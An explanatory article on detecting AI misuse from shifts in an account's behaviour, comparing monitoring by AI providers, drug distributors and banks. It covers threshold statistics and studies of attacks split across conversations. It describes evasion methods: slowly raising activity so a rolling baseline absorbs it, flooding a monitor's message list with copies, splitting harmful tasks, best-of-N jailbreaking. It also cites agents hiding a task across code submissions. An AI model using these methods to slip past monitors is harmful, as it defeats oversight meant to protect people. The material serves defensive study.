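# Detecting misuse from shifts in a user's behavior over time

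## What account-level monitoring is and who already does it

Account-level monitoring means judging an account by its activity over time, across separate conversations, rather than by any one request. Companies that sell access to AI models use it to find people who use the models for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons or other prohibited purposes. Drug wholesalers and banks have done similar monitoring for decades. Wholesalers track pharmacies' orders of controlled drugs, banks track how money moves through accounts, and the law requires both to do so.

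Suppose a chatbot account belongs to the owner of a small plumbing business, who spends January to March asking for help with invoices, a price list and reminders to late payers. In April the plumber asks how a bank's call center confirms that a caller is the account holder. Two weeks later, in a new conversation, the plumber asks for a letter to be reworded to sound more like one from a bank. In May the plumber asks how long a customer has to recall a transfer and which area codes cover three retirement towns. In June the plumber asks for a friendly telephone script for people who are hard of hearing.

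A bank trainee, a novelist or a worried relative might ask any one of these questions, and a chatbot should answer it. Asked in sequence, they look like preparation for defrauding old people by phone.

A request-level filter, which judges one request or one conversation alone, would correctly let all of them through. Making the filter stricter would not help much, because blocking the question about recalling a transfer would also block people who had sent money to the wrong account. The evidence is the combination of requests and the departure from three months of invoices, so a system can find it only by keeping some record of the account.

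In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example from computer security. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks evaluate each interaction individually for customers whose data it does not keep.

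Sometimes repetition alone is a sign of misuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking" in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

### The basic terms

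This kind of monitoring starts from a baseline, the pattern the system treats as normal for a customer. The baseline can come from the customer's own history, which for the plumber means invoices and reminders, or from similar customers, such as other small tradespeople. When the deviation from the baseline reaches a set level, called the threshold, the system automatically flags the order or account for a closer look. A person or another program then has to review it.

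The closer look may turn up an innocent explanation. Suppose the plumber's mother lost her savings to a telephone fraudster in March, and the plumber now gives talks at retirement clubs with a mock letter and a mock call. The record would be the same, word for word, but flagging the account would be a false alarm, because the customer is doing nothing wrong.

Three measures describe how well a system performs, and people often confuse them:

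- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent customers whom the system flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right.
- Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags.

Lowering the threshold generally raises recall, because it catches more fraudsters, but it also flags more people who merely give talks at retirement clubs, so precision tends to fall.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all customers who are misusing the product, which the system's designer does not control. When the base rate is very low, innocent customers outnumber guilty ones by so much that even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. A provider could therefore say truthfully that its system flags only a small share of innocent users, even though most of the users it flags are innocent.

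### What AI providers say they do

Through its cloud service, Azure, Microsoft sells businesses access to AI models to build into their own products. It runs what it calls abuse monitoring on the traffic and describes the system in some detail. In October 2025, it extended its data and privacy documentation from OpenAI's models to "Azure Direct Models", a wider group that includes OpenAI's.

Microsoft's process begins with classifiers, models that sort content into categories. They check both the user's prompt and the model's completion for several kinds of harmful text and images, and assign each a severity level. Many request-level filters stop there. Microsoft feeds the results into a second stage, "abuse pattern capture", which scores the customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says this stage uses algorithms and rules of thumb to assess how often harmful content appears, how severe it is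 and whether the behavior looks intentional. The trend and urgency of the pattern also affect the score. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as do recurring jailbreak attempts, because a customer who trips a filter week after week is unlikely to be doing it by accident.

Microsoft may then sample the flagged prompts and completions, which an AI model reviews by default. Authorized employees may step in when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft gives no thresholds, flag counts or error rates, so its description is evidence of how the system is built but not of how well it works.

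The design also seems poorly suited to the plumber's case. As Microsoft describes it, the second stage relies heavily on what the classifiers have already marked as harmful, so it has little evidence against an account whose requests all pass. Such a system should be better at catching a customer who repeatedly makes forbidden requests than one who combines the results of permitted requests into something forbidden. However, Microsoft offers its list of factors only as examples, and other signals may affect the score.

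Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method aimed more directly at the second kind of customer. The company says it summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for concerns about the account, to find behavior that looks like a violation only in aggregate. It uses this method for potentially harmful cyber activity and for models that operate a computer on the user's behalf. Its investigators also compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical account usage, which in practice serves as a baseline.

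Account-level monitoring depends on what the provider keeps. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, resells models from several developers through a service named Bedrock, and its retention terms differ by developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for most OpenAI models it retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it retains all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes less of a customer's business, but none of the plumber's questions would be stored. If the provider kept all traffic for 30 days, it would hold two or three of them at a time. By June it would no longer have the invoices that made the April questions look odd, and would need to have kept some summary of the account for longer to notice the change.

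Azure's abuse monitoring treats each customer's resource, the unit through which a business connects to the service, as the account, rather than each end user (Qiyang, 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*). If a retailer runs a help chatbot for a hundred thousand shoppers through one resource, their traffic makes up a single record. The feature Qiyang introduced lets such a business look for abusive individuals itself, provided that it sends an identifier for each user. The tool adds up each user's classifier results into a weighted score, then lists either everyone above a threshold or the highest scorers, up to a set number. A list of the highest scorers will contain names even in a month when nobody did anything wrong.

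Some businesses can have part of the monitoring turned off. Microsoft says that customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program may apply for modified abuse monitoring, subject to further requirements. If it approves them, Microsoft does not store their prompts for human review or let its staff read them, though automated checks may still run on content as it passes through. The company warns that this may make detection less accurate.

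### The older monitors

Five trades outside AI offer the most useful comparisons. They differ in what they monitor and in how far the law requires them to monitor it. For example, federal law requires American drug distributors to run a system for identifying suspicious orders. But the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices the trade, confirmed in its *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) that it sets no numerical limits and leaves any thresholds to the firms.

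| Who monitors | What they watch | Is watching a legal duty? | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug distributors | Orders of controlled drugs: size, frequency and departures from the normal pattern | Yes, under the Controlled Substances Act | DEA |
| Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU | Purchases of listed chemicals that do not fit the buyer or the stated use | Yes, under Regulation 2019/1148 | A national contact point |
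| US pharmacies selling pseudoephedrine | Grams sold to each buyer, recorded in a logbook against photo identification | Yes, under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 | Police can inspect the logbook |
| DNA synthesis firms in the US | The genetic sequence in the order, and who the customer is | Federal guidance of 2023 recommends it without compelling it | The FBI, if the firm cannot resolve a concern |
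| US banks | Deposits, withdrawals and transfers, set against what the bank expects of the customer | Yes, under the Bank Secrecy Act | The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network |

Drug distributors and banks come closest to account-level monitoring as AI providers practice it, because both compare a customer's activity with what they have come to expect over time. Pharmacies apply the same legal cap to every buyer of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories use to make methamphetamine, so they need no baseline and make no judgment about intent. DNA synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order, mainly compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. This is closer to a request-level filter with an identity check added. Sellers of explosives precursors, everyday chemicals that can be used in homemade bombs, rely a good deal on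 staff noticing that a sale makes no sense for the buyer in front of them.

AI providers, by contrast, present most of their monitoring as enforcement of their own terms of use, though OpenAI notes that US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug distributor sells tablets, which are easy to count, to a customer it has usually identified. DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)* specifies that the agency's online reporting system is open only to registered firms that distribute controlled substances to other registered firms, so DEA has both buyer and seller on record. An AI provider answers questions, which have no natural unit of measurement. A classifier has to assign each question a number, with some error, before anything can be compared with a baseline.

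The provider may not know who is making a request. OpenAI recommends that businesses building on its models attach a stable code to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole business. The code is optional, and OpenAI advises businesses to scramble email addresses or internal user names before sending them. This anonymity makes splitting easier (dividing a purchase or task into parts, orders, sellers or accounts so that no part looks suspicious) and linking harder (establishing that several accounts or orders belong to one person or group).

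This is a difference of degree. Providers can count some things, such as failed jailbreaks or requests per hour, and they may know a large corporate client better than a hardware store knows a shopper who pays cash for a listed chemical.

The information available to monitors differs more sharply. A drug distributor's records show quantities, dates and addresses, while chatbot conversations can include what people are afraid of. Microsoft reports growing use of conversational AI for personal advice, health questions and emotional support in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), and nearly one in five health-related conversations in Copilot involves someone assessing personal symptoms. Such material can make detection more accurate, because a user may state a purpose that no order form would show, but it can also mislead. OpenAI observes in *Our commitment to community safety*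 (2026) that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, which is partly why its human reviewers read flagged material in context. A false alarm at a drug distributor may delay a delivery to a pharmacy, which can be serious for patients, while one at an AI provider may lead a stranger to read a person's account of an illness or a marriage. Banks fall somewhere in between, since payment records reveal a good deal about a person's life.

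A refusal also tends to achieve less for an AI provider than for a distributor of physical goods. When a distributor holds back a shipment, the tablets stay in the warehouse, and the buyer can try another seller but still has to get tablets from someone. A user who is refused an answer can often find it in a library, through a search engine, from a competing provider, or from a model that runs on the user's own computer, where no provider sees the requests.

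How much the point weakens the case for monitoring depends on what the user wants. An isolated fact is easy to find elsewhere, but it is harder to replace weeks of help with a cyberattack from a capable model that writes the code, tests it and fixes what fails. Closing the account in that case may cause a real delay. Refusing to answer the plumber would achieve little, because a phone book and a bank's website could answer most of the plumber's questions. Any benefit would have to come from the provider acting on the flag by questioning the user, closing the account or making a referral to the police or another authority.

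## Setting a baseline and a threshold

American drug law requires distributors to find orders that depart from the normal pattern, but leaves them to work out what is normal. The requirement is in the U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* section (21 U.S.C. § 832), which also requires distributors' monitoring systems to comply with federal and state privacy laws, and distributors to notify DEA when they discover a suspicious order or series of orders.

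Under the test in section 802(57), suspicious orders may include orders of unusual size, orders of unusual frequency and orders "deviating substantially from a normal pattern". The list is open-ended because in 2018 Congress put the words "may include, but is not limited to" in front of it. A 1971 regulation already covered size, pattern and frequency, and when DEA proposed a new rule in the Federal Register (2020), it complained that some firms had treated those three as the whole test. The agency reads the added words to mean that an order can also be suspicious because of who places it. The proposal may still be pending, since DEA (2026) lists a notice on suspicious orders in July but no final rule on them between June and early December.

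DEA sets no numerical thresholds, and it said in January 2023 guidance that the law does not require firms to have them, though many do. A former DEA official also testified that the agency's policy is not to advise distributors when to ship an order or when to report it, according to Legal Newsline. DEA's Stephen Buzzeo came closest to giving a figure when he told a packaging conference that firms should report suspicious activity such as a sudden five-fold increase, or a new customer who orders more than any other (Healthcare Packaging).

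There are good reasons not to fix a numerical threshold. In its 2020 proposal, DEA criticized firms that relied solely on rigid formulas, because such formulas may miss suspicious orders. They can also flag innocent ones. DEA accepts that a pharmacy may need to order more than usual after looting, or when neighboring pharmacies close and their patients move over. But a distributor that sets its own threshold earns money on every order it ships, which gives it a reason to set the threshold high.

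### The thresholds in the opioid settlement

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) settled lawsuits over the opioid epidemic, and the final agreement of March 2022 imposes ten years of rules on their monitoring programs. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the exhibit that contains the rules, defines a threshold as the total volume of a drug family, or of a particular formulation, that a customer may buy in a given period. The companies must set thresholds for each customer before supplying it with any controlled drugs.

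The exhibit gives no formula. Distributors must mainly use statistical models that suit the data, and the models must take several things into account:

- The customer's size, which the distributor estimates from the drugs it handles that are not controlled. Smaller pharmacies should generally have lower thresholds.
- The customer's own ordering or dispensing history over a set period.
- The history of customers in similar regions or, for a chain, of its other branches.
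- The risk of diversion (leakage into the illegal market) for each drug, which a committee at each distributor reassesses every year.

A model may also account for the customer's type of business, but the distributor must first verify that type as far as practicable. Purchases of uncontrolled drugs are a sensible way to estimate a pharmacy's size, because a pharmacy that wanted to look bigger would have to buy a lot of antibiotics and blood pressure tablets.

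When an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block it and report it to the states that want such reports. Each report needs a specific explanation of up to 250 characters, and "order is of unusual size" is not enough by itself. Distributors can make some exceptions, since an independent monitor samples orders that they decided to ship even though the orders exceeded the threshold.

Until July 2022, AmerisourceBergen's staff reviewed flagged orders and either canceled or approved them, according to *Injunctive Relief*, the company's page of answers for pharmacies. Under the new system, an algorithm flags any line of an order that is unusual in size, frequency or pattern compared with the pharmacy's own history or its peers. The company automatically cancels and reports every flagged line, and ships the rest. It told pharmacies to expect more flags than before.

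Distributors are not allowed to tell pharmacies their specific thresholds or explain how they are calculated. They also cannot warn a pharmacy that it is approaching its limit or suggest that it ask for a higher one. Sales staff are not allowed to take part in setting thresholds. The case for secrecy is strong, since a pharmacy that knew its limit could order just under it every month. But honest pharmacists cannot plan around a limit they do not know, and they may discover it only when a patient's medicine fails to arrive.

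A pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold. The distributor must then find out why, review three months of the pharmacy's dispensing data and, if necessary, visit the pharmacy. If the distributor agrees to the increase, it must record its reasons. AmerisourceBergen generally will not consider a request from a pharmacy that has had relatively few lines canceled. Distributors can also adjust thresholds for seasonal demand, declared emergencies and computer errors, and they must review every threshold at least once a year.

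AI providers such as Microsoft also tend to keep their thresholds secret, which should make their systems harder to game. Secrecy makes outside review more important. Under the settlement, each distributor must explain its method to the monitor every year, so someone outside the company can tell whether the thresholds are reasonable.

### Own history or peer group

Suppose that pharmacies of a certain size order about 3,000 oxycodone tablets a month, and a distributor flags any that order more than 6,000. One pharmacy has ordered 12,000 a month since it opened. Its orders have never changed, so only a comparison with its peers would reveal a problem. Another ordered 1,000 a month for years and now orders 5,000. That is still below the distributor's limit, so only a comparison with its own history would reveal the increase.

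AmerisourceBergen flags a line that fails either comparison, which should catch both pharmacies. But innocent customers can also fail either one. A pharmacy next door to a cancer clinic may order far more than its peers for as long as the clinic stays open.

Peer groups make poor baselines where misuse is widespread. Distributors shipped 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia between 2007 and 2012, according to the Federal Register. A distributor that compared a pharmacy there only with neighboring pharmacies might have considered an enormous order normal.

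For an AI provider, the user's own history is usually the easier baseline, because the provider does not need to know who the user is. The plumber's questions about call centers stand out against three months of invoices even if nobody knows the user is a plumber. To use a peer group, the provider would have to decide which group the account belongs to. Sorting accounts by what they ask about would put a fraudster who asks the same questions as a bank trainee among the bank trainees. The provider could ask users what they do for a living, but their answers would be harder to verify than those a pharmacy gives a distributor.

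### Volume or subject matter

Counting requests would not have caught the plumber, because a handful of odd questions over three months barely changes the total. The plumber may even have used the chatbot less than before.

Distributors face a similar problem when a pharmacy's total orders look reasonable. The settlement therefore requires them to check for "red flags" as well as thresholds, and many of the red flags concern the mix of drugs and customers. Distributors compare a pharmacy's orders of the drugs most often diverted with its orders of uncontrolled drugs. They check whether it favors high-risk formulations, how many of its patients pay cash or live far away, and whether five or fewer prescribers account for more than half of its prescriptions for those drugs. They also look for controlled drugs growing much faster than everything else, which should flag a pharmacy that doubles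 only its oxycodone orders but not one that doubles its whole business.

An AI provider could do the same by tracking the share of an account's requests that concern, say, breaking into computers. A company that hired twenty more programmers would send many more requests, but that share might hardly change.

This approach has two drawbacks. It is less private, because a classifier has to process what people write, whereas a simple count needs only the time of each request. It also produces more false alarms, because the more subjects a system tracks, the more often one of them will look unusual by chance. Suppose it tracks 50 subjects, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm in any week. If the subjects vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. A provider can reduce this chance by tracking only a few subjects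 connected with serious harm, but those might not include bank transfers.

Volume is still useful for detecting automated misuse, such as hundreds of variations on one prompt. The two measures identify different users, so there is a good case for using both and keeping the list of subjects short.

### Accounts with no history

A new account has no history to compare against, so distributors investigate a pharmacy before the first sale. Under the settlement, trained staff interview the pharmacist in charge and obtain a questionnaire that covers the pharmacy's main prescribers, its other distributors and whether any of them has stopped supplying it. If the answers raise concerns that the distributor cannot resolve, it must refuse to sell the pharmacy controlled drugs. DEA's advice to chemical sellers, *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting*, warns about customers who have little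 business background, want to pay cash or are vague about references.

Nobody interviews a new chatbot user. A provider could verify identities, which would deter some misuse but would also turn away people with good reasons for privacy. It could give every new account a low threshold, which would flag many honest newcomers who arrive with a big project. Or it could begin with a peer baseline and rely more on the account's own history as that history grows:

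baseline = w × own average + (1 − w) × peer average, where w = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of weeks the account has existed, and m controls how quickly the account's own history takes over. Suppose m is 8, similar accounts make 2 sensitive requests a week, and this one makes 10. After two weeks, the weight on the account's own history, w, is 0.2 and the baseline is 3.6, so 10 requests still look high. After 24 weeks, w is 0.75 and the baseline is 8, so the same 10 requests look fairly ordinary. That is the right result for a security researcher, but the same calculation would make a user who has been a criminal from the start look ordinary too.

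### Sudden jumps and slow drift

Suppose a provider counts an account's requests about computer security each week. The account has averaged 2 a week, with a standard deviation of 1, so its weekly counts typically differ from the average by about 1.

A simple rule is to flag any week above the mean plus three standard deviations, in this case 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Over the next six weeks, the account makes 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 requests. By the end it has doubled its usual rate, but the rule never flags it because no week exceeds 5. Even if the account made 4 requests a week for ten years, the rule would not flag it, because the rule checks each week separately.

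A running total adds up small excesses instead. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

In this formula, x_t is the current week's count, S_(t−1) is the previous week's total and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a user cannot save up quiet weeks to offset later misuse. The system flags the account when the total exceeds a threshold, h. With k = 0.5, each week adds the number of requests minus 2.5. With h = 4, the result is as follows:

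| Week | Requests | Requests minus 2.5 | Running total | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | +0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 4 | 4 | +1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 5 | 4 | +1.5 | 4.0 | No |
| 6 | 4 | +1.5 | 5.5 | Yes |

In week five the total equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the flag comes in week six.

The running total is worse at catching a short burst. If the account went straight from its usual 2 requests to 6 in one week, the simple rule would flag it immediately, while the running total would reach only 3.5. The running total would therefore miss a user who carried out all their misuse in that week and then left. A provider that wants to catch both sudden and gradual increases can run both rules.

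The comparison also has to account for false alarms. If an innocent account's weekly counts followed a bell curve, the simple rule would flag it about once every 740 weeks and the running total about once every 340, so part of the running total's advantage comes from flagging accounts more readily. Raising h to 5 lengthens its interval between false alarms to about 930 weeks, and it still flags the account in the table in week six. With that setting, the running total produces fewer false alarms than the simple rule and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about 10 weeks on average, compared with 44 for the simple rule.

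Real counts do not follow a bell curve closely, especially when they are small. If requests arrive at random at an average of 2 a week, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the simple rule will flag an innocent account about once every 220 weeks. People also tend to ask questions in bursts, because they work on a project for a few days and then drop it, which makes false alarms even more frequent. The settlement's requirement that models suit the data therefore matters, because a provider that took its threshold from a textbook could be wrong about its false-alarm rate by a factor of three or more.

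### When the baseline absorbs the misuse

The calculations above keep the mean at 2. In practice, a provider has to update it sometimes, or it would end up comparing people with what they did years ago. The obvious method is to average recent weeks, but if those weeks include misuse, the baseline can rise until further misuse looks normal.

If the baseline is instead the average of the previous four weeks, then over the same six weeks and with the original settings, it rises from 2 to 3.5, and the running total reaches only 2.25. If the account continues to make 4 requests a week, the baseline reaches 4 in week eight, and the total is back at zero by week eleven because that rate now counts as normal.

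A patient user could exploit this. Suppose the account starts at 2 requests a week and adds one more every six weeks, reaching 10 in week 49. With the four-week baseline, the count is never more than 1 above the baseline and the running total never exceeds 0.75, so neither rule ever flags the account. With the baseline fixed at 2, the running total would flag it in week 13 and the simple rule in week 25.

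A provider that deletes all traffic after 30 days and keeps no summaries is limited to a baseline of about four weeks. Keeping a weekly count for each account would remove much of this limitation while revealing far less than the conversations themselves.

The distributors' rules offer only partial protection. A pharmacy that asks for a higher threshold has to justify it, but *Injunctive Relief* does not require a similar justification when the model raises the threshold because the pharmacy's orders have been growing. The peer comparison and the check for excessive growth should catch some of these cases, but both could miss a pharmacy that grows slowly in a region where other pharmacies are growing too.

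A provider could do better by not updating the baseline while the running total is above zero, or by comparing each account with an old baseline as well as a recent one. Either method will flag more people whose lives have simply changed. The provider should reset the baseline once a reviewer finds an innocent explanation, so that the same person isn't flagged every few weeks.

### Why a shift says little about intent

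A pharmacy's patients usually change slowly. When its orders jump for an innocent reason, such as a break-in by looters or the closure of the pharmacy across the street, the distributor can often confirm the reason with a phone call.

People can easily change what they ask a chatbot for harmless reasons. A programmer who joins a security team starts asking how attackers break into servers. A student begins a toxicology course and asks about lethal doses. A woman whose father has started taking morphine asks how much is dangerous, and a novelist asks for a poison that a village doctor would miss. All four may suddenly change their habits, concentrate on a sensitive subject and keep asking for months, which is the pattern the formulas detect.

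How strongly a shift suggests misuse depends on how much more common it is among misusers than among other users. Suppose that 80 percent of misusers change their habits in a given quarter, and 10 percent of other users do. Seeing a shift would then multiply the odds of misuse by eight. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, the chance that a user whose habits changed is a misuser would be about one in 1,250. That might justify an automated second look, but not closing the account.

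Providers can rule out some innocent shifts by checking whether many accounts have changed at once. Thousands of people may ask about a serious software flaw in the same week after it makes the news, and a new model that writes better code will attract more requests for code. Subtracting the average change across similar accounts would remove many of these shifts, much as distributors adjust for seasonal orders. It would not help the woman whose father is taking morphine, because similar accounts would not have changed in the same way as hers.

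The lack of a shift is not good evidence of innocence, because someone who opens an account to commit fraud may ask about fraud from the first day and never change.

AmerisourceBergen's practice of acting on every flag without review would therefore be a poor model for AI providers. When the company cancels a line of tablets, the pharmacy can request a higher threshold and back this up with records of what it dispensed. The woman asking about morphine has no such records. She may have explained in her first message that her father had just come home from the hospital, but a system that only counts requests would not use that information.

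## Finding a harmful task spread over many conversations

A count of requests, even when sorted by subject, shows a provider how often a user asks about something but not what the user has obtained. If a harmful project needs five components that are harmless on their own, and a user gets one a month from a chatbot, a monitor can find the project only if it keeps some of the content of earlier conversations.

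*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) started this line of testing. It measures how much an attacker gains by splitting up a harmful task and whether a monitor with a memory of each user can detect the attack.

Splitting a harmful task across conversations can make it much more likely to succeed. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested two harmful projects, phishing (using fake messages and websites to steal passwords) and an incendiary weapon, on nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each of the 1,080 runs presented one project in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or across separate conversations with no shared history. A run succeeded if the models supplied at least half of the items on a scoring list. The success rate was 18.7 percent with a single prompt, 26 percent within one conversation and 37.4 percent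 across separate conversations, largely because models refused less often when shown less of the project. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference with two of the nine models, but an attacker can choose which model to use.

### What the monitor remembers

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors that differ mainly in what they keep.

A monitor that keeps no information between conversations is effectively a request-level filter. It uses a language model to judge whether the responses in each conversation are malicious.

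**The 20 most suspicious messages.** The provider writes descriptions of harmful capabilities. An embedding model turns each description and each message the monitor receives into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program scores each message by its similarity to the closest description. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring messages across all of the user's conversations, and a language model reads them together and gives one verdict.

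One method keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the harmful projects they are worried about and the components each one requires. After each conversation, a language model reads only what the assistant produced and marks every component the assistant supplied. The marks stay on the user's checklist from one conversation to the next, and the program flags the user when a set share of any one project's components has been marked.

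Suppose a project has components A to E, and the system flags a user who has four of the five:

| Conversation | Components supplied | Checklist so far | Total | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 1 | No |
| 2 | None | B | 1 | No |
| 3 | D | B, D | 2 | No |
| 4 | B again | B, D | 2 | No |
| 5 | A | A, B, D | 3 | No |
| 6 | E | A, B, D, E | 4 | Yes |

Neither the ordinary conversation nor the repeated request for B changes the checklist. A judge that has no memory of earlier conversations would never see more than one component at a time. The top-20 list might include all four components, unless too many other messages looked worse.

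A flag from the checklist also comes with a reason, so it is easier to check than a bare verdict of "malicious". A reviewer can look up the four components and see whether the assistant supplied them.

The threshold of four is a compromise. Waiting for all five components would delay review until the user had collected everything, while a threshold of three would flag more people who needed those components for something else. A user who got two of the components from a library would never reach four.

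### How well they worked

The test used 336 scenarios, which Isak and Dressman drew from attack attempts and from WildChat-1M, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The same language model did the judging in all three designs. Besides precision and recall, they reported the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays low if either number is low, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging almost nobody or almost everybody.

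| What the monitor keeps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Top 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Checklist | about 95.5% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, the monitor without a memory caught 75 attacks and raised 3 false alarms. The top-20 list caught 121 with 7 false alarms, and the checklist caught 126 with 6. Adding either kind of memory therefore caught about 50 more attacks, a much larger difference than the five attacks between the two kinds.

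Five attacks out of 168 is too few to show that the checklist is better. Isak and Dressman rely more on a second test, in which they copied the messages from one conversation many times, as an attacker might do to push other evidence off the list. With up to 15 copies, the top-20 list caught between 59 and 71 percent of 100 attacks. With 20 copies, enough for a single message to fill the list, it caught 44 percent.

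The checklist's recall ranged from 62 to 73 percent in the same test. Copies cannot remove a mark from a checklist, so this variation probably came from the language model marking the same material differently on different runs. If so, chance alone can change the result by more than the three-point difference between the two designs in the main test. Deleting duplicates before ranking the messages is also a simple, partial remedy for flooding.

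Like precision, F1 depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the test had ten times as many harmless scenarios and the checklist made mistakes at the same rate, it would raise 60 false alarms instead of 6, and its F1 would drop from 84 to 71 percent. The proportion of harmless cases among real users is far higher than even this larger test would have.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two kinds of harm. They assumed that users do not change their behavior to avoid the monitor and that each person has one user ID, although a real attacker could open several accounts. The checklist also finds only projects that experts have broken into components in advance, so it would miss the plumber unless somebody had listed telephone fraud against the elderly. It counts every component equally, although some are much harder to get than others.

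### Why reading everything is not the answer

Modern language models can read very long documents, so a provider could skip the list and the checklist and give a model the user's whole history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. The paper compared it with judging each conversation alone and with using a list of the 50 highest-ranked messages, the approach that Isak and Dressman adapted for their top-20 design.

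Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to spot by having another model rewrite the user's messages in each conversation that the single-conversation judge had flagged. The model tried to make the messages look like authorized work, stopping when the judge passed them or after six failed attempts.

| What the model reads | Attacks found before rewriting (of 26) | Attacks found after rewriting (of 26) | False alarms on look-alikes (of 14) |
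|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The whole history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A list of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

Reading a user's whole history worked no better than judging single conversations, even though the history never filled more than 15 percent of the model's context window. In six of the rewritten attacks, the single-conversation judge still flagged at least one conversation, but the model that read the whole history did not flag the user. A few odd conversations among dozens of apparently authorized ones seem to have looked like routine noise.

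Azarafrooz's test was small and used one family of models with untuned prompts. The rewriting targeted the judge of single conversations, so an attacker who targeted the list might have beaten it more often. Even the best of the three flagged 3 of the 14 look-alikes. These false alarms deserve as much attention as the attacks, because many innocent users do work that resembles an attack.

A monitor with a crude memory of earlier requests can do worse than one with no memory. *TwinGate* (2026) concerns traffic that a provider cannot trace to particular users. In its experiments, a monitor that simply read a sliding window of requests had a false-alarm rate above 10 percent.

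Within a single conversation, however, monitors catch more misuse when they use the earlier messages. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which contained a harmful task that the user had split into innocent-looking requests. Each monitor could flag at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts. In the main results for split tasks, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78 percent of the harmful transcripts, while the three main designs that used the earlier messages caught 93 to 96 percent.

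Many of those flags came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. The share was 17 to 50 percent for the monitors that used the history and 33 percent for the one that read only the current message. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

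A monitor can flag a user too early. In the plumber's case, an early flag would come in April, after a single question that many innocent people ask, so it would be correct partly by luck.

The timing figures are also somewhat inflated. Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold on the same transcripts they used to score it. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' replies, which may make the transcripts easier to tell apart than real ones.

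Pramod and colleagues cite related work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on AI agents that hide a task of their own across several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the hidden task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. Together with Azarafrooz's results, this suggests that providers should focus more on what information a monitor retains than on how much it can read.

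### What users have obtained and what they seem to intend

The checklist records what the assistant has supplied, but not the user's explanation for wanting it. Isak and Dressman argue that this makes the checklist harder to evade. Anyone can claim to be a student or a security tester, but a component has to work to be useful, which limits how far the user can disguise it.

Azarafrooz's rewriting test supports the first half of that argument, since changing only the explanations roughly halved the number of attacks that two of his monitors found. Nobody in either study tried the same rewriting on a checklist, so the second half is still a plausible guess.

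Pramod and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving two monitors the same conversation history. They asked one about the apparent purpose of the tasks and the other about the agent's current action. On split tasks, judging actions lowered the share of harmful transcripts caught only slightly, from 96 to 94 percent, but raised the share of well-timed flags from 17 to 43 percent.

The difference was much greater for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The monitor that judged purpose flagged at least 63 percent of the harmless transcripts at any setting that flagged anything, because the hidden instruction shows bad intentions whether or not the agent obeys it. The monitor that judged actions caught 99.7 percent of the successful injections within the 10 percent limit. In account-level monitoring, a record of those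 bad intentions would go on the account of the user, who is the victim.

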